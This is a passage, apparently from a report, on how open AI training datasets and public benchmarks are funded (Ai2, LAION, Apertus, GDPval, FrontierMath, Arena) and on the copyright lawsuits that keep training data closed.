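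Ai2 then announced four releases over a week, starting on 30 November. The first, Olmicro, is a family of five language models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 published the models' training data and code, along with 1,707 checkpoints. It designed Olmicro as a successor to Pythia, for researchers with modest equipment. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on a single machine with eight chips, and pretraining the largest takes about a week on sixteen such machines.

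On Ai2's own set of tests, the largest Olmicro scored 56.5, almost the same as SmolLM3, a Hugging Face model of similar size, at 56.7. Olmicro trained on 5.27 trillion tokens, less than half of SmolLM3's 11.2 trillion. Ai2 also fitted a trend line to the scores of the four smaller Olmicro models and used it to predict the largest one's score to within 0.3 points. If this holds more widely, a university group can try an idea on models it can afford and estimate how it would work on a larger one.

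The second release, on 1 December, was DR Tulu 2, a 4-billion-parameter model that researches questions by searching, with its code and data.

Ai2 was therefore still publishing complete datasets eight months after Farhadi left. But the Olmicro models are very small. NVIDIA's largest Nemotron 3 has 550 billion parameters, about 200 times as many as the largest Olmicro. Small models may be better for research on how models learn because people can afford to retrain them. There is less reason than in 2025 to hope that a charity will provide an open equivalent of the leading commercial models, though Olmo-core 3 suggests that Ai2 still plans to train larger models.

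### LAION's videos and the Swiss model

Public money pays for other open projects, including some benchmarks and some collections of openly licensed text. LAION, a non-profit group that began in Germany, made the open image datasets behind several well-known image models. In August 2026 it released LAION-BVD, a video dataset. To build it, Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) extracted 1.3 billion video addresses from Common Crawl, tried to download 130 million of the videos, and got 80 million. Those videos total 13.5 million hours, about eighteen times as much as InternVid, the largest earlier public dataset of general video. Nearly all come from YouTube.

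Only part of this collection is easy to use. Researchers need captions to train a model that connects video with language, and the team used an AI model from Alibaba to caption 55 million short clips. The clips come from 3 per cent of the downloaded videos and total 168,000 hours, less than a quarter of InternVid's 760,000. Anyone can download the captioned clips and the addresses from Hugging Face, but research institutions have to ask for the full set of videos. LAION permits research use only, as ImageNet did.

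The captioned clips seem to be good training data. A model trained on 10 million of them scored an average of 3.3 percentage points higher across several tests than one trained on a similar number of clips from InternVid.

Most of the paper's authors work at publicly funded institutions, including the University of Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the Jülich research centre, which has one of Germany's national supercomputers. Jülich also provided computing for LAION's earlier models through public grants. Jenia Jitsev, who co-leads the video project, runs a laboratory at Jülich. Helmholtz, the German research association that includes Jülich, reports that people have downloaded models by Jitsev's LAION team more than 100 million times.

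But LAION needed a company's help with the hardest part, downloading the videos. Video sites limit automated downloading, so the team used 2,000 virtual servers and a residential proxy network, which routes requests through ordinary home internet connections. LAION thanked a business called Grass for access to its data infrastructure. A government department might not want to pay directly for a method like that, even to collect videos that anybody can watch.

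Switzerland has gone further with public funding. In September 2025 two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released a language model called Apertus in 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions. The Swiss government is the main funder of all three institutions. They trained Apertus on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, and roughly 40 per cent of the text was not in English. The team published the scripts that prepare the training data, so others can rebuild it from public sources while those sources remain available. Blankvoort and colleagues gave top marks to Apertus's training-data summary.

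### The proposal for public AI

Joshua Tan, of a campaign group called the Public AI Network, and colleagues want governments to do such things routinely. They argue that open-source software flourished because anyone with an ordinary computer could contribute, which is no longer true of large AI models. Training one takes thousands of chips, and even running one is expensive. They propose four changes:

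1. Governments would fund data, training, and the computers that run finished models.
2. Researchers, local groups and others outside the large companies would have the right to use and adapt competitive models.
3. Institutions that answer to the public, such as universities, national laboratories and nonprofits, would host and maintain the models.
4. Governments would encourage or require companies to make commitments on openness, safety and community control.

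Tan and colleagues compare AI to highways, libraries and water. They cite BLOOM, an open alternative to GPT-3 trained on a French public supercomputer, and EleutherAI models trained on a computer at a US national laboratory. They single out LAION, whose audio model had 14 million downloads in January 2026, as evidence that volunteers with public computers can match private companies. Jitsev, who is part of LAION, is one of the paper's authors, so the example is not disinterested.

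Most of the proposal is about models, but its argument is stronger for data. A model that millions of people use needs chips for every answer, which is why Tan and colleagues call the largest models "impure public goods." A dataset is expensive to make but fairly cheap to store. A funder with a fixed budget can therefore keep publishing data long after serving a popular model would have exceeded that budget.

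One objection is that companies already provide enough open data. NVIDIA has published about 12 trillion tokens of pretraining text without government funding. But its licence for most of that text allows little besides training, whereas Ai2 lets researchers examine its data too. Tan and colleagues add that any company can change its mind about openness, as Meta did with its open models.

Another objection is that governments could require companies to be more open. Tan and colleagues reply that regulation can prevent harm but does little to guarantee that people get anything useful. Compulsory publication would also discourage companies from making costly datasets, as it discouraged the access seller in the earlier example.

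Another objection to public funding is that open data also helps companies that publish none. OpenAI trained GPT-3 mostly on Common Crawl, and Tan and colleagues worry that large firms absorb what volunteers produce. Excluding these firms would be hard to enforce and would waste some of the benefit, but taxpayers may reasonably ask why the richest companies in the world should get the data for free. Tan and colleagues want commitments in return but don't specify what a company should owe for using public data.

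### Slow decisions, pay and corporate gifts

Tan and colleagues concede that bureaucracies are often slow and struggle to attract talented people. In response, they cite successful public projects such as GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope. These projects are good evidence that governments can build ambitious things, but not that they can do so quickly. Hubble reached orbit in 1990, seven years later than planned, with a faulty mirror that astronauts had to correct.

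AI developers cannot wait that long. The NSF and NVIDIA announced their award to Ai2 in August 2025, and the computers came into service almost nine months later. That is more than twice the gap of about four months that Mozilla estimated between the best open and closed models. LAION's video dataset had a similar delay. LAION released it in August 2026 using addresses from web crawls up to March 2024, so it contains nothing from the two years before its release. Delay does less harm to data than to models, because old text and video remain useful for training, while people soon stop using outdated models.

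European governments have also divided their money. Tan and colleagues describe separate publicly funded models for French, Finnish, Swedish, Norwegian and Italian, none with enough computing to approach the leading models. Twenty institutions have since formed OpenEuroLLM, which has more than 10 million hours of computing on shared European machines. But the models it has released so far are small and, by the paper's own account, unremarkable.

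Pay is a harder problem. The $152 million award comes to $30.4 million a year over five years. Spent entirely on salaries, that would be about $152,000 a year for each of Ai2's roughly 200 staff, with nothing left for computers. Leading AI companies pay their researchers much more. Lambert, who considered joining one, does not blame colleagues who did, and says scientists cannot easily get support for work in the public interest. Pay was not the only reason people left. According to Hilf, Farhadi wanted to work at a scale that Ai2 could not afford.

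Universities keep some good researchers on lower pay by giving them freedom, students and the right to publish. Ai2 offered much the same and still lost most of the team that made it prominent. A public body might do better by employing a stable group to make and maintain datasets. That work takes less computing than training the largest models, so the staff would have less reason to leave for a company with more chips.

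Public AI also depends on companies. NVIDIA supplied slightly more than half of Ai2's joint award. The cluster runs on NVIDIA's chips, so part of the money probably came back to the company as sales. This is not improper, and NVIDIA publishes its own data for much the same reason. But a company can end such support for reasons unrelated to the research.

Jensen Huang resigned as NVIDIA's chief executive in November 2026. In *Open-source AI without Jensen*, Lambert (2026) described open models as one of Huang's more ambitious personal bets and predicted that funding for them would "very likely dry up". He thinks NVIDIA still has a financial reason to support them, because a market dominated by a few large AI developers would leave it with customers big enough to design their own chips, but he doubts that a new management busy with other problems will give them much attention.

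NVIDIA has since announced the first Nemotron 4 model for early 2027, so it has not abandoned its own open models. Its support for other organizations' open models is less certain. Ai2 already has the machines that the joint award was meant to provide, so the current project is fairly safe. The award runs out in about 2030. To replace it at the same size, Ai2 will need either a new contribution from NVIDIA or about twice as much from the NSF.

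## The view that companies will keep paying for public benchmarks

Charities and governments may struggle to keep paying for open training data, but AI companies fund public benchmarks themselves. Even companies that hide their training data commission and publish tests, and pay others to run them. One view is that this will continue because a company gains when competitors take its test, while releasing its training data would help them build better models.

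### Why a company wants rivals to take its test

If a company reports that its model completed 40 per cent of a set of office tasks, a customer can't tell whether that is impressive without rival models' scores on the same tasks. Google and Facebook wanted to keep ImageNet's classification contest for much the same reason.

Scores are useful for more than selling models. Developers use them to choose between the many versions of a model they make. If academics work on the same benchmark, the company can use the methods they find. Scores also help a company or a government decide whether a model is safe enough to release. A company could run a safety test in private, but outsiders have more reason to believe a result they can repeat.

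The publishing rule leads to a quite different result for a test than for training data. Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing a test brings a company $6 million in reputation and $2 million in improvements from other laboratories that report faulty questions. Rivals can use the test to find their own weaknesses, which costs the company $1 million of its lead, and the legal risk costs another $0.5 million. The company gains $6.5 million by publishing the test, whereas the access seller in the earlier example would have lost $72 million by publishing its training data.

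To limit contamination, companies often publish only part of a test.

### OpenAI's GDPval

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to measure how well AI models do professional work. To choose the tasks, its researchers started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of American GDP (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025). From each sector, they picked up to five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations, which include lawyers, nurses and film editors, earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

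Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, often with files attached, and the professional's finished product, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. Another professional from the same occupation then compares the model's product with the human one without being told which is which. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work is judged as good or better.

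OpenAI published the requests and files for 220 tasks and kept the other 1,100 private. Because an expert needs more than an hour for each comparison, it also offered an automated grader. The grader agreed with the experts 66 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent agreement among the experts themselves.

GDPval helped OpenAI sell its models. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) announced that leading models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times more cheaply than experts, but added that these figures left out human checking. Patwardhan and colleagues included that checking and calculated much smaller gains from the same test, which make a weaker advertisement. When an expert reviews GPT-5's work and redoes whatever is not good enough, the expert finishes between 1.12 and 1.39 times faster than without the model, at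 a cost between 1.18 and 1.63 times lower.

OpenAI also used the test to improve its models. Its researchers tested whether further training would help an experimental version of GPT-5 do better on GDPval, and it did. They also instructed GPT-5 to check how its documents looked before submitting them. This cut the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors from 86 to 64 per cent and, together with some changes to the software around the model, raised its win rate by 5 percentage points.

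To assess safety, OpenAI asked additional experts to judge how bad GPT-5's losing entries were. They rated about 3 per cent as catastrophic, meaning the work would be dangerous in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. Those cases would not have been visible in an average score.

Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, came first of the seven models in OpenAI's test, matching or beating the human professional in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly, but Claude produced better-looking documents and slides. By publishing a test that its own model had lost, OpenAI gave customers a reason to believe later results in which its models do better. The comparison was not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used long dashes and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

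### Tests from companies that sell data

Companies that sell training data publish tests too. In September 2025, Scale AI launched SEAL Showdown, a public ranking of AI models. According to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), SEAL Showdown ranks models for different regions, professions and age groups, using votes from people in more than 100 countries. The voters are unpaid but get free use of models that would normally cost them hundreds of dollars a month.

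A public test is one way around Arrow's paradox, because a data company can use it to show how well it recruits people and checks their work without giving away anything it hopes to sell. The results can also create demand. If a ranking shows that most models do badly with nurses or with speakers of a certain language, AI companies have a reason to buy data from those groups, and the company that ran the test can supply it.

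The same incentive is a reason for caution, because a company that sells data benefits when its test finds weaknesses. Scale also has a conflict of interest when it ranks Meta's models, since Meta owns almost half of Scale.

### FrontierMath's owner and its secret answers

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original problems written by expert mathematicians. A specialist typically needs several hours to solve one, and the hardest take days. Epoch publishes models' scores but has kept nearly all of the problems secret so that nobody can train a model on them.

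The November announcement did not mention that OpenAI was paying for most of the work. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that the model had solved about a quarter of the problems. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support the same day, but did not explain who owned the problems or who could read them.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms the following month, after complaints from contributors and others. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It had the questions and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch was still finishing, and would receive only the questions for those. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

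OpenAI later commissioned a harder set, Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a stronger arrangement, in which Epoch withheld both the questions and the solutions for 20 of the 48 problems.

| Part of FrontierMath | Problems | OpenAI has the questions | OpenAI has the solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set, shared | 250 | Yes | Yes |
| Original set, held out | 50 | Yes | No |
| Tier 4, shared | 28 | Yes | Yes |
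| Tier 4, held out | 20 | No | No |

The contract barred Epoch from naming OpenAI publicly without OpenAI's permission. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before OpenAI announced o3. OpenAI therefore controlled when the public learned of its role, and the news came out when OpenAI had a good score to report.

Epoch had asked the mathematicians to sign confidentiality agreements and keep the problems out of email and online editing tools to prevent leaks. Many of them assumed that no AI company would see their work. Epoch told only some of them that an AI laboratory was paying, and did not name it. By its own account, its contract allowed it to tell all of them that the sponsor was an AI company, so Epoch was responsible for that omission, even though OpenAI had delayed the public announcement.

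Many critics worried that OpenAI would train its models on the problems. Epoch's staff said OpenAI had agreed not to, but only verbally. An OpenAI researcher said the company had not used the problems to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1. Outsiders cannot check either statement.

A company can benefit from the problems without training on them. It can test every experimental version of a model on them and keep the changes that raise the score. Competitors get only what Epoch tells them about finished models. Some critics saw this as a betrayal of contributors who had hoped to warn the public about dangerous abilities and had instead given OpenAI a better way to develop them.

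Epoch conceded that it should have been clearer. It promised to contact the contributing mathematicians individually, to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they start, and to disclose sponsorship publicly. But it defended the partnership. It had approached several possible funders, and the investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot, but building several hundred problems of this quality took far more money. Epoch also argued that an industry sponsor makes a benchmark more influential.

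Tier 4 offers a small test of whether OpenAI's access inflates its scores. If OpenAI had trained on the shared problems, its models should do better on them than on the held-out ones. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 problems at least once. Five of those eight were held out, so it solved 25 per cent of the held-out problems and 11 per cent of the shared ones.

That is the opposite of what cheating would produce. Eight solved problems are too few to settle the question, and the two groups may differ in difficulty. The result is also weak evidence on whether OpenAI gained by running the shared problems on unfinished models, because a change that makes a model better at mathematics should improve its scores on both groups.

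OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch released this version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 per cent of the problems, and has made twelve of its 338 problems public.

### How Epoch pays its way

Epoch now depends far more on charity than on AI companies, at least for the money whose source it discloses. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more. Nearly all of that money comes from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has given Epoch $47.8 million since 2022, including $22.7 million for general support in October 2026. The other listed donations total about $2.2 million, excluding one from Schmidt Sciences for which Epoch gives no figure.

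A general grant lets Epoch choose its own projects and refuse contracts with bad terms. Refusing would have been harder in 2024, when Epoch was looking for someone to pay for FrontierMath. But one funder now supplies about 96 per cent of the donations with known amounts, so Epoch would be in trouble if that funder stopped giving.

Epoch still works for the companies whose models it tests:

- OpenAI paid for FrontierMath itself. In 2026 it also paid for an audit of the benchmark's data and for software to check answers in a new collection of unsolved problems.
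- Google DeepMind paid for model evaluations in 2025 and, in 2026, for a FrontierMath test of its "AI co-mathematician".
- xAI paid for model evaluations in 2025.
- Anthropic paid for a small pilot of a new benchmark in 2024.

Google DeepMind therefore paid for results on a test that its competitor had commissioned, which fits the argument that a sponsor gains when rivals take its test. Epoch doesn't publish the value of these contracts, so readers cannot compare them with the donations. Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants to avoid subsidising its clients, and it puts any profit into its public research.

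Epoch requires full editorial independence over anything it publishes and has promised to disclose sponsorship and access to data. It also invests some of its money in chip and AI companies, because it expects its work to matter most if those shares do well. These holdings give it an interest in the industry's success, though not obviously in any one company's benchmark score.

### How Arena became a business

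Unlike Epoch, which took company money to build a test, Arena built its test first and later found that companies would pay for it. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site then shows the models' names and adds the vote to a free public ranking, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google regularly cite when they release models.

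Simply counting each model's wins would reward models that faced weak opponents. Arena instead uses a statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every model a strength. If model A has strength *a* and model B has strength *b*, the chance that A wins a vote is:

**a ÷ (a + b)**

A model of strength 3 should beat a model of strength 1 in three votes out of four. Arena finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to points. A 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of votes, and a 10-point lead between 51 and 52 per cent.

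Chatbot Arena's founders turned the project into a company in April 2025. They had not yet settled on a business model but were considering charging AI companies for evaluations, according to Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. They promised that the ranking would never favour any provider.

LMArena began its paid service in September 2025, when it had more than 3 million monthly users. In *AI Evaluations*, it offered detailed analysis of how a model performed with those users, samples of their feedback, and agreed delivery times. It promised to keep its ranking free, evaluate every model by the same method, and leave its main datasets public.

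| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Arena becomes a company |
| May 2025 | It raises $100 million |
| September 2025 | It launches paid evaluations |
| December 2025 | Annualised revenue reaches $30 million |
| January 2026 | It raises $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion |
| June 2026 | Annualised revenue reaches $100 million |
| October 2026 | It raises $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion |

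The revenue figures are from The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), and the information on the October funding round is from HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Annualised revenue is a recent period's sales scaled up to a year, so $100 million means about $8.3 million a month. Customers pay for what they use, and Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, acknowledged that the income is not recurring like a software subscription. A few large customers could cut Arena's revenue sharply by testing less.

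Arena's public ranking and its paid service depend on each other. Visitors come for free access to good models, and Arena uses their votes to produce the evaluations it sells. The investment research firm Sacra points out that companies can use the paid service to test unfinished models on real users before release. It also notes that Arena's business depends on neutrality, because the service would lose its value if customers thought companies could pay for a higher rank.

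However, AI companies mostly pay for private, detailed results on their own models, and the public ranking is a by-product. Angelopoulos says Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which sell human judgements and other training data to AI companies. Sacra sees a risk that the largest AI companies will bring this kind of testing in-house, using feedback from their own customers. The free ranking could then lose the income that supports it, even if those companies kept spending heavily on evaluation.

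### The dispute over Arena's ranking

The most detailed criticism of Arena, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), appeared in April 2025, before Arena had a paid service. Singh, Nan and colleagues examined 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, included the paper in its 2025 programme.

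Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company that sells language models and competes in the ranking. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's open-weight models was appearing in few votes. Others came from universities and from Ai2, whose models also appear on Arena. These interests don't make the findings wrong, and the paper discloses Cohere's.

The main complaint in "The Leaderboard Illusion" was about private testing. Arena let companies enter unreleased models under false names and publish a score only for the model they eventually released. Singh and colleagues found 27 such versions from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google over three months, and none from university laboratories.

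A company that enters many versions and publishes the best can gain in three ways. Some versions are better than others, and finding the best one is a legitimate use of a test. Some score high by luck, because a limited number of voters happened to like their answers. Others suit Arena's voters without being better for anyone else.

Cohere entered two identical copies of one model to measure how much luck affects scores. They scored 1,069 and 1,052 points, and four other models fell between them. Cohere then entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The researchers also simulated the gain from entering multiple versions but reported it inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

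They also found large differences in how much data companies collected. For every vote, a user's question goes to two models, and a company that runs its own model for Arena can keep the questions it receives. They estimated that OpenAI's models received 20.4 per cent of the data and Google's 19.2 per cent. All 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent, and 41 models with fully open data and code received 8.9 per cent. On its busiest day, a model from Google or OpenAI could appear in 34 per cent of votes, compared with at most 3.3 per cent for a model from the start-up Reka.

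Users ask similar things from month to month, so old questions are good preparation for new ones. About 7 per cent of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. The researchers trained three copies of a small model for the same number of steps, each with a different share of Arena data. They then compared each copy with a Llama model of similar size on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users.

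| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the model's win rate, while its general knowledge fell slightly. The model therefore learned to give answers preferred by Arena's users, or at least by the AI model that judged the answers in this experiment.

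Arena replied within days in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the simulated gain from private testing depended on how much the researchers had assumed versions would vary, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private versions and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new users vote. It noted that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margin of error. It also said that its testing rules had been public since March 2024, that any company could use them, and that it had tested nine unreleased Cohere models since January, two or three times as many as for companies such as OpenAI.

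Arena's estimate of the effect of luck is probably more accurate, because luck fades as votes accumulate. An 11-point gain would win a model fewer than 52 per cent of votes against an otherwise equal one. But scores in the ranking are close together. Cohere's two identical copies were 17 points apart, with four models between them. Even a small gain could move a model up a few places, and companies advertise their rank more than their score.

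Much of the argument about data shares was over definitions. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8 per cent for open models and put the true share at 40.9 per cent. The lower figure covers only models whose data and code are also open. Adding Singh and colleagues' separate figure for open-weight models gives 38.6 per cent, close to Arena's number. Arena says it shows strong models more often to give users a better experience, and the largest companies happen to have many of them.

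Arena also objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions with an AI judge, so a 112 per cent gain on it does not mean the same gain in the live ranking. The objection is fair, but Arena did not offer a better measurement of how much its data helps. Singh and colleagues have the stronger case here, since the companies that appeared most often could also learn the most from Arena's users.

Arena stressed that it published scores only for models that companies released. The programmer Simon Willison thought this avoided the main point, because a company could still try dozens of versions, release whichever scored best and leave the other scores unpublished. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and to limit how many versions a company could test at once, perhaps to three.

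Arena chose milder remedies. It promised to state that every provider may test several versions, and to mark retired models. If a company has tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena will label the winning score "provisional" until it has collected 2,000 new votes. The new votes can correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that is high because the company selected a version that especially appeals to Arena's voters.

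Meta's Llama 4 shows how far a company might go to rank well on Arena. According to Surge AI, Meta tuned a version for the ranking that answered a question about the time with bulleted options, bold text and emojis instead of a plain reply. Surge also reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52 per cent of them. That figure needs some caution, because Surge sells human judgements to the same companies as Arena and has an interest in showing that the public judges badly. The Llama 4 example still shows that a popular answer may not be a useful one.

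### Biased scores or chosen subjects

There is little evidence that sponsors have skewed scores in their own favour. OpenAI published GDPval even though a rival's model ranked first, and GPT-5 Pro did no worse on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could not see than on those it could. Epoch and Arena also work for several competing companies. Epoch would risk losing Google DeepMind as a client if it favoured OpenAI, and Arena would damage the service it makes its money from if it sold places in its ranking.

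Unequal access is better documented and does not require anyone to cheat. OpenAI can consult most of FrontierMath's solutions, while its competitors cannot. On Arena, the companies with the most models in the ranking collected the most questions. A sponsor with such access may make real improvements to its models, but partly by practising on something close to the test. Held-out problems show whether a model has memorised answers, but they do not protect against this advantage.

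The influence of money is clearest in what the benchmarks test. GDPval leaves out manual work, jobs that need a company's own software, and tasks that depend on talking to colleagues. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this and give practical reasons, but the remaining tasks are also roughly the work that OpenAI hopes to sell. FrontierMath problems require answers that a program can check, so the benchmark does not test whether a model can write a convincing proof. These choices don't make the scores false, but they leave readers with more information about the abilities that companies want to develop than about anything else.

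Competition between sponsors does not solve this, because they may all prefer the same subjects. None gains much from a test in a language with few paying customers, or from one that makes every model look dangerous. Commercial demand does extend to some safety evaluation, such as the index Arena released in October 2026 of how AI departs from human values in real use. Governments can pay for tests that companies neglect, as France does with compar:IA, which collects votes on how well models answer in French.

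Charities can also start a test that companies later help to maintain. In December 2025 Schmidt Sciences paid for a pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of problems mathematicians had not solved. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's answer-checking software the following year, after the subject had been chosen.

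## Whether law or competition keeps training data closed

AI companies pay for public benchmarks, but most keep their training data secret. They may do so mainly because they fear copyright claims, in which case clear rules on what they may copy and share would lead some of them to publish again. But if their main reason is to stay ahead of rivals, the data would stay private even if courts settled every copyright question.

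Companies' own explanations for withholding training data are unreliable, because a company that admitted to fearing lawsuits would help the people suing it. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it stopped describing its data in 2023. Blankvoort and colleagues blame both law and competition. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, a paper on EleutherAI's website, says people commonly cite the threat of litigation to explain why both companies and public-interest groups now disclose less about their data. The legal explanation is more convincing for public-interest groups, since they have no commercial lead to protect.

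### How publishing adds to the legal risk

A company that trains on copyrighted text in private copies it. American law gives copyright owners a separate right over distribution, which the company may also infringe if it publishes the dataset, because everyone who downloads the files gets the full books or articles.

The usual defence is fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four things:

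1. The purpose of the use, including whether it is transformative, meaning that it does something new with the work.
2. The kind of work.
3. How much of the work the user copied.
4. The effect on the market for the work.

Training a model on a novel serves a different purpose from reading it, which helps the company on the first fair use factor, the purpose of the use. Publishing a downloadable file that contains the novel is harder to defend on that factor and much harder on the fourth, the effect on the market, because the file can replace a bought copy. A company could therefore win the argument over training and still lose the argument over publishing.

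Publishing also makes the copying visible. An author who suspects a company of privately training on a book has little evidence, because a model can learn from a text without repeating it word for word. If the dataset is public, the author can search it for the title. A developer that published its synthetic data might also reveal a breach of contract, because OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' output to build competing models.

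A court can award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The award depends on the number of works, not downloads, so a popular dataset doesn't expose its publisher to higher damages than an obscure one with the same contents. Publishing mainly raises the chance that somebody sues and wins. Owners can usually claim these awards only for works they registered in time. Book publishers often register their books, but few people register ordinary web pages, so publishing a dataset of books carries much more legal risk than publishing one of web pages.

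### Books3 and the lawsuits that followed

Shawn Presser, an independent developer, released Books3 in 2020 so that people outside OpenAI could train on something like the company's private book collections. The dataset held the text of about 197,000 books from a private file-sharing site, and EleutherAI included it in The Pile. Books3 attracted little attention outside the field for more than two years.

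In February 2023 Meta published a paper on its first LLaMA model that listed every source of training data and its share of the mix, as OpenAI had done for GPT-3. One source was Books3. In July the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelists Richard Kadrey and Christopher Golden sued Meta, and their complaint relied on that paper. The next month the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, got the site hosting Books3 to remove it. *The Atlantic* then published a search tool that let authors check whether their books were in Books3.

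Other authors used the same public record to sue Bloomberg, which had named The Pile as a source for its financial language model, and later NVIDIA, Databricks and Apple. One group also sued EleutherAI but later dropped that claim. Authors sued OpenAI as well, but because OpenAI had never revealed what was in its Books2 collection, they had to argue from the collection's size that only pirate libraries could have supplied so many books.

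Meta's Llama 2 paper came out 11 days after Silverman and the novelists sued the company. It described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Meta must have written most of the paper before the suit, so that suit probably did not cause the change, but programmers and artists had already sued other AI companies. Meta gave the Llama 2 weights away and sold no access to the model, so it had less of a lead to protect than OpenAI did. Fear of lawsuits therefore explains why Meta disclosed less about its data better than competition does.

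Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, wrote in June 2025 that lawsuits had hardly changed where companies got their data but had sharply reduced what they disclosed about it. She said researchers at some companies had told her group that they could not release work on data because of lawsuits. This is second-hand evidence from someone who wants more openness, but it is among the few reports of what company researchers say in private.

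### Why LAION withdrew LAION-5B

In 2022 LAION released LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion image links with captions. Stability AI used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In December 2023 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that more than 3,000 entries probably pointed to images of child sexual abuse. Outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION withdrew the list, compared it with records held by child-protection groups, removed 2,236 links and published a cleaned version of about 5.5 billion entries in August 2024.

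LAION withdrew its dataset because Stanford researchers found links to illegal images in it, not because of copyright or competition. The researchers could find the links because the list was public, and nobody outside a closed company can run the same search on its private images. Criminal law therefore gives developers a reason for secrecy that no copyright ruling would remove, although LAION took only about eight months to repair the dataset.

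Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sued LAION for copyright infringement because it had downloaded one of his pictures to check that the picture matched its caption. A Hamburg court ruled in September 2024 that the German exception for scientific research covered the download, and a higher court upheld the result in December 2025. LAION published only the picture's web address, so the courts did not have to decide whether a research group may distribute the pictures themselves.

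### What American courts have decided

Copyright owners had brought 80 suits against AI companies in the United States by February 2026, according to a count on UBC Wiki. The main rulings on fair use came from three of these cases. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarised all three in July, and an appeals court has since decided one of them.

| Case | What the defendant did | Ruling on fair use | Position in late 2026 |
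|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | Trained a legal search tool on a rival's summaries of court decisions | Not fair use | Upheld on appeal, 29 September 2026 |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Trained Claude on books and kept a library of pirated copies | Training was fair use, the pirated library was not | Settled for $1.5 billion |
| Kadrey v. Meta | Trained Llama on pirated books | Fair use, on the evidence the authors presented | Claim over sharing the files continues |

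The start-up Ross Intelligence built a search tool that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. It trained the tool partly on headnotes, the short summaries that editors at Thomson Reuters write for its Westlaw service. Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled in February 2025 that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes, ABA Journal reported. The appeals court agreed, finding that Ross had used Westlaw's work to build a competing product and that this was "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

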